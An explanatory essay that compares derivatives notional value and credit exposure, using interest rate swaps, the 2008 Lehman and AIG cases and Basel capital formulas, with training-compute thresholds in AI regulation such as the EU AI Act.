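# Nominal compute and effective risk: what AI rules can learn from notional value and credit exposure in finance

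## Notional value, credit exposure and training compute

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something outside it, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or the price of oil. Companies, banks and investment funds use derivatives to insure themselves against price changes, or to bet on them. Regulators measure the size of a derivative in two main ways. The notional amount is the face sum on which the contract's payments depend. The credit exposure is what one party could lose if the other went bankrupt. The notional amount is often hundreds of times the credit exposure, so a rule based on one can apply to quite different firms from a rule based on the other.

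Governments now face a similar choice over AI. The European Union's AI Act singles out certain models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Anyone with the developer's records can count those operations, but the count doesn't show how many copies of the model the developer runs or what those copies can do.

### An interest rate swap

Suppose a bank and an insurer sign a five-year interest rate swap on $100 million. Each year the bank owes the insurer a fixed 4%, or $4 million, and the insurer owes the bank a short-term market rate on the same $100 million. If that rate averages 3.5% in the first year, the insurer owes $3.5 million, so the bank pays the difference of $500,000. The swap gives the insurer a steady income and protects the bank if rates rise. The $100 million, called the contract's notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands.

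On the first day the swap is worth nothing to either side, because the two chose 4% so that the payments they expected would balance. Suppose that three years later rates have risen, and a new two-year swap would carry a fixed rate of about 5.1%. The bank still pays 4%, so it saves $1.1 million a year against the going rate for the remaining two years. Those savings have a present value of about $2 million, so the swap is now a $2 million asset for the bank and a $2 million debt for the insurer.

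If the insurer fails that afternoon, the bank has to pay somebody else about $2 million to step into the insurer's place. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors and central banks that writes international bank standards, calls this the replacement cost and defines it in *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* as the larger of zero and the contract's current market value. The replacement cost can't fall below zero because, if rates had fallen and left the swap worth minus $2 million to the bank, the bank would gain nothing from the insurer's collapse. It would still owe the money to the insurer's creditors, and the insurer would be the one exposed to the bank. The risk in a swap can therefore move from one party to the other, unlike in an ordinary loan, where only the lender bears it.

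The $2 million is today's exposure. Rates may climb further before the bank can close out the contract, so banks add an allowance for growth, called the potential future exposure. To estimate it, a bank usually simulates thousands of paths that rates might take and picks a value that the exposure would exceed in only 1% or 5% of them. If that value were $3.5 million, the allowance would be $1.5 million. (The Basel Committee's guidelines on *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) use the term for the whole $3.5 million.) Capital rules have also long allowed banks to estimate the allowance with a shortcut, multiplying the notional amount by a set percentage, which makes the risk figure depend partly on the notional amount.

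Two things reduce the exposure, and the first is netting. The bank and the insurer probably have other business together, so say there is a second $100 million swap, worth $1.4 million to the insurer. Without a netting agreement, whoever winds up the failed insurer could demand the $1.4 million in full and leave the bank to queue with the other creditors for its $2 million. A netting agreement merges the contracts into a single debt, so the bank's exposure falls to $600,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, points out in its *Quarterly Report on Bank Trading and Derivatives Activities* (2026) that netting works only where the courts will enforce the agreement, and only for the contracts it covers. A bank cannot offset what it owes one customer against what a different customer owes it.

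Collateral reduces the bank's exposure further. If the insurer has already handed over $500,000 in cash or government bonds, the bank stands to lose $100,000. Collateral adjusted daily as prices change is called variation margin, and extra collateral held against future changes is called initial margin. The two swaps have a combined notional amount of $200 million, but the insurer's failure today would cost the bank $100,000, plus an allowance for what might happen before the bank closed out the swaps.

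### The same gap across the whole market

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, collects figures twice a year on over-the-counter derivatives, which parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) gives the latest totals, for the end of December 2025. ISDA is the industry's trade association and clearly prefers the smaller numbers, but the data come from the BIS. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has more recent figures for US banks, in its release on the second quarter of 2026.

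| | World, over-the-counter, end of 2025 | US banks, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | $844.6 trillion | $300.5 trillion |
| Market value before netting | $22.8 trillion (2.7% of notional) | $3.1 trillion (1.0%) |
| Exposure after netting | $3.4 trillion (0.4%) | $0.29 trillion (0.1%) |

The columns use different definitions, so the gap between 0.4% and 0.1% does not mean that US banks are four times as careful. The world figure for market value adds up the replacement values of all open contracts, whichever side they favour, while the US figure counts only what customers owe the banks. Both bottom rows leave out collateral, which would reduce them further. The OCC found that in March 2026 banks held collateral worth 139.6% of their net exposure, but some of that exposure can still be uncovered, because a hedge fund's surplus collateral does not cover a corporate customer's shortfall.

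Notional totals grow so large partly because of how traders leave a position. In *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2025), Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter note that derivatives dealers often cancel out one contract by signing another in the opposite direction. For example, a bank that wants to get rid of a $100 million swap may take on a mirror-image swap with a third party. This removes its interest rate risk but doubles its notional amount.

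The notional total for OTC derivatives rose 20.7% in 2025, partly because more dealers reported and a weaker dollar raised the dollar value of contracts in euros and pounds. The BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) put the additional dealers' share at 11% of the notional total. Headline counts in both finance and AI depend on decisions about what to include.

Notional and exposure can also move in opposite directions. Between March and June 2026, the notional amount of derivatives at US banks rose 1.3% while their net exposure fell 10.6%. Banks of very different sizes can hold similar notional amounts. In March, JPMorgan Chase's main bank had $4 trillion in assets and Goldman Sachs's had about $750 billion, but each held derivatives with a notional amount of a little over $60 trillion. The OCC says notional "does not provide a useful measure of market or credit risk".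 It still publishes the figure because changes in notional are a reasonable guide to how much business a bank is doing and where operational problems might arise.

### Counting operations

The basic unit of AI compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can do per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

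Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the chip time and money needed to reach the legal thresholds in place in 2024. Clark assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip, with a top speed of about 2,000 trillion operations a second, would do useful work at 40% of that speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, plus 50% for bugs and failed runs, this would cost about $104 million. Reaching 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much. Prices have changed since, but training compute is still the chips' effective speed times their running time times the number of chips.

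Training compute may indicate how dangerous a language model could be because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next word in enormous amounts of text and slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, after each error. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts. Researchers have found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as the model, the data and therefore the compute grow, a pattern known as scaling laws. Lower loss has in turn tended to come with better performance at tasks that nobody set out to teach, perhaps because predicting the next line of a computer program, for example, is much easier if the model can follow the program. Developers acted on this pattern by using more compute, and Heim and Koessler estimate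 that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability for two reasons. First, better algorithms reach the same loss with fewer operations, so the same count yields more capability each year. Effective compute tries to correct for this by multiplying the raw count, or nominal compute, by a factor for better algorithms. Second, developers can improve a model after pretraining by fine-tuning it on particular tasks or giving it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty would, while fine-tuning usually used around 1% as many operations as pretraining. Those figures date from 2024, before reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, took up a large part of some training runs. Even so, a developer could improve a model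 a great deal while barely raising the count.

Inference compute is the number of operations it takes to run a model after training. As a rule of thumb, a model uses two operations per parameter for each word fragment it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of a thousand fragments, and some 50 billion such answers would use as much compute as a training run of 10^25 operations. A popular model can write that many. Training compute does not include any of this, although the number of copies running greatly affects how much good or harm a model can do.

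### What a legal threshold does

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value, and whoever is above it gets more scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the value at 10^26 operations, and the EU set it at 10^25.

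A compute threshold identifies which models to scrutinize, much as a tax office might audit everybody above a certain income without accusing them of fraud. The EU's law does presume that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", but most of the resulting duties are to investigate and take care: the developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should serve as an initial filter and should not determine by themselves whether a risk is acceptable. That decision calls for capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, or for thresholds on the estimated risk itself.

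A filter has to be easy to apply and available early, which is the best argument for counting operations. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capability tests track risk better, but these tests require a model, and their results can't be used to decide which models to test in the first place. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, likewise describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best options for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

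Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had doubts about compute thresholds, and asked whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that thresholds are a sensible first step, and that dropping them would impose burdens on startups that suit only the biggest companies. Much of this disagreement goes away once you separate choosing whom to examine from judging what the examination finds. But a dangerous model below the threshold may well go unexamined, and no amount of care in the later steps makes up for that. This is a worse error than including a harmless model, which only gives its developer some unnecessary paperwork.

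### The comparison

Nominal compute may be related to deployable capability roughly as notional value is related to credit exposure. Deployable capability means what a developer's systems can do in use, given the model, the number of copies running, their tools and access, and the safeguards around them.

Notional value and training compute are alike in that both can stay the same while risk changes. When the insurer posts collateral, the bank's exposure falls but the notional amount stays at $100 million. When a developer restricts a model to a few vetted customers, less can go wrong, but the training compute stays the same. Risk can also rise. Higher interest rates took the bank's exposure from nothing to $2 million under an unchanged contract, and a developer can connect an existing model to the internet and a set of hacking tools without using any more training compute. Potential future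 exposure also has a rough counterpart in what the same model might later be able to do with better tools and further fine-tuning.

The AI side of the comparison is harder to measure. Another dealer would quote a price close to the bank's $2 million, but nobody quotes a price for deployable capability. Developers and outside testers estimate it with evaluations, which can miss some of it.

No published work seems to develop this comparison, although several borrow from financial regulation. The nearest is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk and likens its approach to risk-weighted assets, a bank's total assets with risky ones counted more heavily than safe ones. It concedes that risk weights are imperfect estimates, but says they are useful because they make firms write an estimate down, tie it to controls and let outsiders review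 it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, draws a different lesson from finance. It proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, as American law does with financial firms and insurers, because criteria for individual models quickly go out of date.

In a credit default swap, the seller insures the buyer against a borrower's failure to repay. If a bank sells protection on $100 million of a company's bonds and the company defaults, the bank owes the difference between the bonds' face value and what they are still worth. It pays $60 million if the bonds are worth 40 cents on the dollar and $100 million if they are worthless. In this contract, the notional amount is therefore the most the bank can owe. A FLOP count gives no such maximum, so a regulator who knows that a model took 10^25 operations to train still cannot work out the most harm it could do.

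## Lehman Brothers and AIG in 2008

The buyer of a credit default swap pays the seller a regular fee for insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt, so the swaps written on a company can add up to more than the company has borrowed.

These contracts caused alarm twice in two days in September 2008. On the 15th Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy, and many people feared that the sellers of protection on its debt would owe hundreds of billions of dollars. They owed about $5 billion. On the 16th the Federal Reserve rescued American International Group (AIG), an insurer. AIG's supervisor had known for more than a year roughly how much protection the company was selling, and had judged the risk low.

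### Lehman: from $400 billion to $5.2 billion

The press reported around $400 billion of swaps on Lehman's debt, according to Euromoney's *Protection sellers face high payouts in Lehman CDS auction*, although Lehman had only about $155 billion of bonds outstanding. The amount sellers owed depended on what those bonds were still worth. After a default, the industry holds an auction to set one price for everybody. On 10 October, 14 dealers submitted quotes for Lehman's bonds, and the auction set the bonds' value at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed the other 91.375 cents.

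Payments on $400 billion of Lehman swaps would have come to $365.5 billion. American Banker's *Auction Sets Lehman Credit Swap Payouts* reported that Andrea Cicione, a strategist at BNP Paribas, expected payments of more than $270 billion. At the same payout rate, that forecast implies about $300 billion of swaps.

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settles most US share trades, had a better figure from its electronic register of credit default swaps, which contained about $72 billion of contracts on Lehman. In a statement carried by DerivSource (2008), DTCC blamed some of the confusion about the size of the swap market on surveys that counted each trade twice, once for each side. But double counting would only raise $72 billion to $144 billion, so a good part of the $400 billion was probably guesswork.

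The $72 billion figure was slightly low. According to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Management of Recent Credit Default Swap Credit Events* (2009), a review by regulators from seven countries, dealers had not yet registered all their older trades with clients, or the trades too unusual for the system. The regulators nevertheless confirmed the final payment, and the firms they interviewed reported no serious trouble making it.

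If every seller had paid every buyer separately, they would have paid $65.8 billion on the $72 billion of registered swaps, at 91.375 cents on the dollar. DTCC offset what each pair of firms owed each other, which left about $21 billion. The major dealers then settled through CLS Bank, an institution that settles foreign exchange trades, which combined each firm's payments with all the others into a single sum. On 21 October, sellers paid buyers $5.2 billion, which was 7% of the registered swaps and a little over 1% of the rumoured $400 billion.

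A small example shows why the last step removed so much. Suppose dealer A has sold $100 million of protection on Lehman to dealer B, B has sold $100 million to dealer C, and C has sold $90 million to A. The swaps total $290 million, and at the auction price the three dealers owe one another $265 million. Offsetting between pairs removes none of this debt, because no two dealers have contracts running in both directions. But B pays out what it takes in, while A pays $91.4 million and receives $82.2 million. If all three settle together, A pays C $9.1 million and nobody else pays anything. In practice, dealers end up in such chains because, as with the interest rate swaps described earlier, they often leave a position by signing an opposite contract with somebody new.

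Some payments that year were small for reasons other than netting. DTCC's *2008 report* put the swaps affected by 11 defaults and similar events at about $285 billion, and the money paid at $12 billion. Part of that difference came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the US government took over. Their bonds kept between 91.5% and 99.9% of their face value, so even a seller with nothing to offset owed very little.

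The $5.2 billion figure also depended on everyone paying. If C had gone bankrupt before the auction, A would still have owed B $91.4 million, and would have had to claim the $82.2 million C owed it, less any collateral it held, from C's remaining assets. A's net position of $9 million doesn't reflect this risk. The gross total is useful because it indicates how much the net figure depends on other parties paying. AIG was listed as a participant in the Lehman auction, and by then it needed government money to survive.

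### Why the fear was reasonable

When Lehman failed, there was no hard public information on the volume of Lehman swaps or the net amount due, according to the BIS's *Three market implications of the Lehman bankruptcy* (2008). A money market fund deciding on 16 September whether to lend to a bank overnight couldn't tell whether the bank resembled dealer B, which owed nothing overall, or a dealer that had sold protection and bought none. Knowing the $72 billion figure would not have helped, because the fund needed to know that particular bank's position. Refusing to lend would lose the fund one night's interest, but lending could lose it most of the loan if the bank failed.

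The positions that some sellers had disclosed were modest. American Banker listed a large bond fund run by the investment firm Pimco, which had sold protection on $105.4 million of Lehman debt, and a unit of Primus Guaranty, which had guaranteed $80 million and had $820 million in cash and liquid investments to pay claims. Jeffrey Rosenberg, a strategist at Bank of America, said fears about the auction were overblown because most of the economic damage had already happened. Lehman's bonds were trading at about 13 cents on the dollar the day before the auction, so sellers already expected to pay about 87 cents. Rosenberg turned out to be right, but his argument about the market as a whole did little to reassure a lender who needed to avoid the one badly exposed firm.

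DTCC called the claim that the industry lacked a central register "grossly misleading". The register did exist, but outsiders couldn't look up Lehman in it. DTCC released its estimate of about $6 billion in net payments only in October, nearly four weeks after the bankruptcy. The BIS thinks the earlier uncertainty probably contributed to the volatility in money markets, where banks and funds lend to each other for short periods. In November, DTCC began to publish weekly gross and net totals for the 1,000 borrowers with the most swaps written on them (DTCC, 2008). The Federal Reserve had asked for this.

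### AIG's $527 billion

AIG's swaps came from a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products, which ran much of its business from London. Most of its contracts covered the "super senior" layer of a pool of debts. For example, if other investors bore the first $200 million of losses on a $1 billion pool, AIG would pay only for losses beyond that. The people who set these thresholds tried to make a payout unlikely even in a severe recession, and AIG collected fees on contracts that it never expected to pay out on.

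The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency supervising AIG, examined the business in early 2007. Its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007) put the notional amount at $467.4 billion, up 30% from $360.9 billion a year earlier. The supervisors still called the risk low, partly because AIG had spread it over a diversified portfolio.

By the end of 2007 the total was $527 billion. AIG's *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, divides it by type:

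| What AIG insured | Notional amount | Fall in market value by end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion | None recorded |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion | None recorded |
| Corporate debt and pools of corporate loans | $70 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Total | $527 billion | $11.5 billion |

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that pays investors from a pool of other debts. A multi-sector CDO mixes several kinds of debt, and in AIG's case many were mortgage bonds. Of the $78 billion, about $61.4 billion had some exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. The multi-sector CDOs made up 15% of the notional total but produced 98% of the loss.

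The contracts in the first two rows totalled $379 billion, almost three-quarters of the headline figure, but posed a much smaller problem. European banks had bought most of this protection to reduce the capital their regulators required them to hold, and AIG expected them to cancel it once new capital rules came in. By late February 2008 they had cancelled or were cancelling $54 billion of it. AIG paid nothing to end these contracts and sometimes received a fee.

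The diversification that had reassured the supervisors gave limited protection on the rest. Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG Financial Products, told investors in December 2007 that the multi-sector business covered 20,000 separate obligations. But a fall in American house prices could damage thousands of them at once.

### One-way contracts and collateral

AIG couldn't shrink its position as the Lehman dealers had. In a transcript that accompanies the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), Cassano described its swaps as "very one sided" and said that they had no two-way market. In the example above, AIG would be a dealer that had sold protection to both B and C and bought none. It could offset its obligations only against what others owed it, and the buyers of its swaps owed it little besides their fees. A firm that wanted to sell AIG an offsetting contract would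 also have had to price a customized bundle of debts that rarely traded.

AIG had also posted no collateral at the start for most of these swaps, but many required it to post collateral later if the insured CDO lost value. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), AIG also had to post more if its own financial condition worsened. If AIG had insured a CDO for $100 million and the market price fell to $70 million, a simple version of such a contract would require AIG to hand the buyer $30 million, even if the CDO was still making every payment on time. These collateral demands left AIG short of cash long before the pools had lost enough to trigger a payout.

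Nobody had a reliable figure for the loss. On 5 December 2007 AIG told investors that it was about $1.5 billion, but without two favourable adjustments that AIG didn't disclose, the estimate would have been $5.9 billion. By 28 February 2008 AIG was reporting $11.1 billion for the end of 2007, and its auditors had found a serious weakness in how it valued the swaps. This is a problem for anybody who wants to replace headline totals with estimates of risk. The headline total of $527 billion was a poor measure of the danger, but it didn't depend on which adjustments AIG's staff chose to make.

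The loss on the multi-sector swaps had reached $19.3 billion by the end of March. AIG argued in a letter to US securities regulators that its actual credit losses would be lower, because crisis prices exaggerated the damage. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the eventual loss on these swaps at more than $30 billion. This doesn't prove AIG wrong about the credit losses, because AIG ended $62 billion of its swaps late in 2008, when prices were still very low. But being right would not have reduced AIG's collateral payments in the meantime, because they followed market prices.

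By 31 July 2008 the collateral calls on the multi-sector swaps totalled $16.1 billion, according to AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008. AIG's parent company had started that month with $17.6 billion in cash. On 15 September, the day of Lehman's bankruptcy, the three main rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating by two or three notches. AIG estimated that its financial products unit would quickly need more than $20 billion to post collateral and end contracts. Over the next 15 days or so the unit needed about $32 billion.

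### The first rescue loan

On 16 September the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake in the company (*AIG fallout increases calls for counterparty disclosure*, 2009). AIG borrowed about $37 billion before the two sides signed the full agreement six days later. According to the GAO, the Federal Reserve wanted AIG to be able to meet its new obligations to the buyers of its swaps, and feared that those buyers would suffer large losses if AIG failed.

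Securities lending also drained AIG's cash. Its life insurance subsidiaries lent bonds to other firms, took cash as security, and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds, AIG had to give the cash back, but it could no longer sell the investments for what it had paid. It paid out $5.2 billion to them on 15 September alone. McDonald and Paulson put the eventual loss on securities lending at $21 billion or more. In the tables that AIG (2009) published under political pressure, government support up to the end of 2008 covered $22.4 billion of collateral for the swaps and $43.7 billion for the firms that had borrowed its securities. Another $27.1 billion or so went to the buyers of the swaps through Maiden Lane III, a company that the Federal Reserve funded to buy their CDOs in exchange for cancelling the swaps.

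Even a perfect breakdown of the $527 billion swap total would have left out a large part of what the rescue money paid for, because securities lending isn't a swap. Both businesses also lost money when American mortgages fell in value.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report blamed AIG's poor risk management and the deregulation of derivatives, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. State insurance regulators had no power over the swaps, although these worked much like insurance, and the commission thought AIG had managed to pick a weak federal supervisor. Congress later wrote rules for swap dealers partly because of AIG. The supervisor's 2007 review suggests that missing information was only part of the problem, because the staff had the notional total, knew it was growing fast, and accepted AIG's explanation of why it was safe.

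### Offsetting and concentration

A gross total adds contracts together whether or not they cancel one another out, and however likely they are to lose money. Lehman's headline figure overstated the danger mainly because many of its contracts cancelled out. The main problem with AIG's total was that it did not show which contracts were more likely to lose money. The total was alarming if read as a maximum loss, but supervisors could not tell from it that they should look at the $78 billion before the $379 billion.

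The problem gets worse as the total gets larger. In the same October 2008 statement, DTCC tried to reassure readers by noting that less than 1% of the swaps in its register related to particular residential mortgage securities. The register held $34.8 trillion of contracts, so 1% was $348 billion. AIG's multi-sector swaps would have made up about 0.2% of the register.

Credit exposure, the usual alternative to notional value, would also have missed the danger that AIG wouldn't pay its customers if supervisors had calculated it only from AIG's side. AIG had little to lose from the failure of a customer who owed it only fees, and its annual report for 2007 put the average credit rating of its derivatives customers at AA, which suggested they would pay. To see the danger, a supervisor would have had to add up the customers' exposures to AIG, or ask AIG how much cash it would need if CDO prices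 fell and the rating agencies downgraded the company in the same week.

Only part of this carries over to AI. Two opposite swaps can cancel each other, but a developer's second model doesn't undo what the first one can do, so a count of training operations can't be netted down to a much smaller figure. Concentration is a closer match. If a developer fine-tuned a copy of a general-purpose model to find flaws in other people's software, the copy could well be more dangerous than the original while adding very little to the total number of training operations.

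## How bank capital rules turn notional value into exposure

Bank regulators had to deal with the gap between notional value and risk long before AIG's rescue, because they require every bank to hold enough capital to cover its likely losses. Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank, plus the profits it has kept. When borrowers fail to repay, capital absorbs the losses before depositors lose anything.

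A swap puts far less money at risk than a loan of the same size. Regulators therefore convert each derivative into the size of a loan with roughly equal risk, called the credit-equivalent amount.

### The 1988 method

In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. It put assets into a few broad classes and gave each a weight. Cash and the debts of rich countries' governments had a weight of 0%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to companies 100%. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million company loan and $4 million for $100 million of mortgages.

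For an interest rate swap, the bank began with the replacement cost, counting only contracts that had positive value to it. It then added an allowance for potential future exposure, equal to 0.5% of the notional amount if the swap had a year or more to run and zero if it had less. The Committee set higher percentages for currency contracts (5% for a year or more, 1% for less) because exchange rates are more volatile and the two sides exchange the principal at the end. It derived its figures by studying how matched pairs of swaps would behave under different assumptions about volatility.

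A new ten-year swap on $100 million was worth nothing to either side on the first day, so its replacement cost was zero. The allowance was $500,000, so the bank treated the swap as a $500,000 loan. The Committee also capped the risk weight for customers in these markets at 50%, because most of them were "first-class names". The swap therefore needed $20,000 of capital, while a $100 million company loan needed $8 million, 400 times as much.

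A few supervisors thought that daily market values didn't belong in the rules, and the Committee let them use a cruder method. Under this method, a bank ignored the swap's current value and took 1% of the notional amount for a contract of one to two years, plus 1% for each additional year. This put the same ten-year swap at about $10 million, twenty times as much. The Committee said a slightly more cautious figure was fair for a bank that wasn't updating its exposure. The difference here was much more than slight, although it would narrow if rates moved in the bank's favour and the replacement cost rose. The Committee described all of these percentages as provisional.

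The Committee was much stricter about netting. Many swap contracts already contained a close-out clause, which nets the swaps between two parties if either fails. The Committee refused to count these clauses, because no court had tested them and lawyers couldn't promise that a liquidator would respect them. Banks could net only where a new contract had legally replaced the old ones. So if a bank held two exactly opposite ten-year swaps with one customer, its exposure was $1 million, twice that of a single swap.

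By the mid-1990s the Committee had come to accept close-out netting wherever a bank had written legal opinions that the courts of each relevant country would uphold it. But its new formula always kept at least 40% of the allowance required without netting. The Committee had also raised the allowance to 1.5% of notional value for interest rate contracts with more than five years left. The two opposite swaps therefore had allowances totalling $3 million before netting, and still counted as an exposure of at least $1.2 million, although whatever the bank gained on one it lost on the other.

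### The current formula

In 2014 the Committee replaced this method with the standardised approach for counterparty credit risk, or SA-CCR. Critics had complained that the old percentages were too low for the price swings of recent crises, and that the method ignored whether customers posted collateral regularly. They also thought its treatment of netting too simple. The Basel Committee's *The standardised approach for measuring counterparty credit risk exposures* (2014) repeats these criticisms and gives the new formula:

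Exposure = 1.4 × (replacement cost + potential future exposure)

The replacement cost accounts for netting and collateral, and the potential future exposure covers the next year. The Committee took the 1.4 multiplier from its rules for banks that use their own models, where it covers risks the rest of the calculation leaves out, such as customers defaulting just when they owe the most.

Apply this to the same new ten-year swap on $100 million, assuming that the bank pays the fixed rate and neither side posts collateral. The replacement cost is zero. The allowance starts from the notional amount, which the bank multiplies by a number called the supervisory duration. The formula for this is

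Supervisory duration = (e^(−0.05 × S) − e^(−0.05 × E)) / 0.05

where S is the number of years until the payments start and E the number until they end. Here S is 0 and E is 10, which gives (1 − 0.6065) / 0.05, or about 7.87. This is roughly what an income of $1 a year for ten years is worth today, if money loses 5% of its value for each year you have to wait for it. If market rates rise by one percentage point, the bank saves $1 million a year on its $100 million swap, and ten years of those savings are worth about $7.87 million.

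Multiplying $100 million by 7.87 gives an adjusted notional amount of $787 million. This agrees with the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which gives $78.694 million for a ten-year swap a tenth of this size. The adjusted notional is larger than the original because it measures how sensitive the swap is to interest rates. A one-year swap on $100 million has an adjusted notional of about $98 million.

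The bank then multiplies by a maturity factor, which is 1 for any contract without regular collateral and with at least a year left. It also multiplies by +1 if the contract gains value when rates rise, or by −1 if it loses value. This swap gains value when rates rise, so its effective notional amount is +$787 million.

The last input is the supervisory factor, which is 0.5% for interest rates and gives an allowance of $3.93 million. That is what the bank would gain if rates rose by half a percentage point. The Committee set the factor to match a kind of average exposure over the coming year. The simulations described earlier would usually give a larger figure.

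Multiplying $3.93 million by 1.4 gives an exposure of about $5.5 million. That is eleven times the 1988 figure for the same contract, but only 5.5% of the notional amount.

Suppose the bank then signs a second swap with the same customer on identical terms, except that it receives the fixed rate. The second swap has an effective notional of −$787 million. The Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk*, the current text of the rules, lets banks add the two effective notionals because both swaps are in dollars and have more than five years to run. They sum to zero, so the allowance is zero. The swaps' market values also cancel, whatever happens to rates. The bank's exposure has therefore fallen from $5.5 million to zero, even though its total notional has doubled to $200 million.

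A few changes to the example show what the result depends on. All the swaps below have a market value of zero.

| Contracts with one customer | Notional amount | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-year swap | $100 million | $5.5 million |
| The same swap, with collateral adjusted daily | $100 million | $1.7 million |
| Two opposite ten-year swaps, with a netting agreement | $200 million | Zero |
| Two opposite ten-year swaps, without a netting agreement | $200 million | $11.0 million |
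| A ten-year swap and an opposite four-year swap, with a netting agreement | $200 million | $4.1 million |

Daily collateral reduces the exposure because the bank needs protection only from the customer's last payment until the bank replaces the swap. The rules set this period at a minimum of ten working days and cut the allowance to 30% of its former size. If a customer hands over more collateral than it owes, the allowance shrinks further, but the Committee set a floor of 5% of the full amount.

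Without an enforceable netting agreement, the bank must calculate its exposure on each swap separately, and the exposures add up to $11 million. The total is the same if the bank signs the second swap with a different customer, because it then has two customers who could fail while owing it money.

The four-year swap offsets only part of the risk because four-year and ten-year interest rates usually rise and fall together, but not by the same amount. The Committee sorts interest rate contracts into bands of under one year, one to five years, and over five years. Contracts offset each other fully within a band and partly across bands. The effective notional amounts here are +$787 million and −$363 million. The Committee's formula combines them into $593 million, compared with $424 million from simple subtraction. Contracts in different currencies don't offset each other at all, nor do contracts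 of different types, such as an interest rate swap and an oil contract.

### What the conversion needs

This works only because the contract specifies what each side pays at any given interest rate. If rates rise by one point, the bank, the customer and the supervisor can each calculate the bank's gain to the dollar.

Converting notional value into exposure also requires a history of prices. Every supervisory factor incorporates estimates of past volatility, and the factors vary widely. The exposure on a one-year, $100 million contract is about $0.7 million if it depends on interest rates, $5.6 million for a currency, about $45 million for a single company's shares, and $56 million for electricity prices, which is 80 times the interest-rate figure.

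The Committee deliberately kept these categories broad. Every company's shares get the same factor, 32%, whether the company runs a water utility or develops untested drugs, and banks may not substitute their own volatility estimates. The Committee calls this approach pragmatic because it keeps the calculation simple and makes banks in different countries use the same figures.

The factors are much less trustworthy for contracts without a good price history. Suppose a bank buys five-year protection on the $1 billion pool from the AIG example. The seller pays only for losses beyond the first $200 million, so the notional amount is $800 million. If the bank classes the pool as investment grade, or fairly safe, its exposure to the seller under the formula is about $5 million. By the end of 2007, AIG's swaps on mixed pools of mortgage debt had lost 14% of their notional amount, which on $800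 million would be about $115 million. The replacement cost would have reflected such a loss only once somebody had put a reliable price on the contract.

Exposure depends on the law as well as on statistics. The current rules still require written legal opinions on netting for each relevant country, and if any supervisor involved is dissatisfied with them, neither party may net. The $11 million exposure in the table falls to zero only because lawyers are confident that a court would uphold the netting.

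Little of this is available for converting training operations into deployable capability. Scaling laws connect compute to pretraining loss, but no contract or formula connects that loss to the damage a model could do. Interest rates change constantly and the changes are recorded, whereas serious AI incidents are few and rarely resemble one another. A developer's safeguards are somewhat like the close-out clauses of 1988, which might well have worked but had never been tested in court. The Committee gave banks no credit for those clauses until the banks could show that they would hold, and an AI regulator could treat safeguards the same way.

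### Banks' own models

SA-CCR is for banks that don't have permission to use their own models. From the late 1990s, regulators let large banks model the risk of their trading portfolios. Basel II, the 2004 version of the rules, let them model the risk of their loans as well. One good reason for this was that under the 1988 rules, a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to the risky one.

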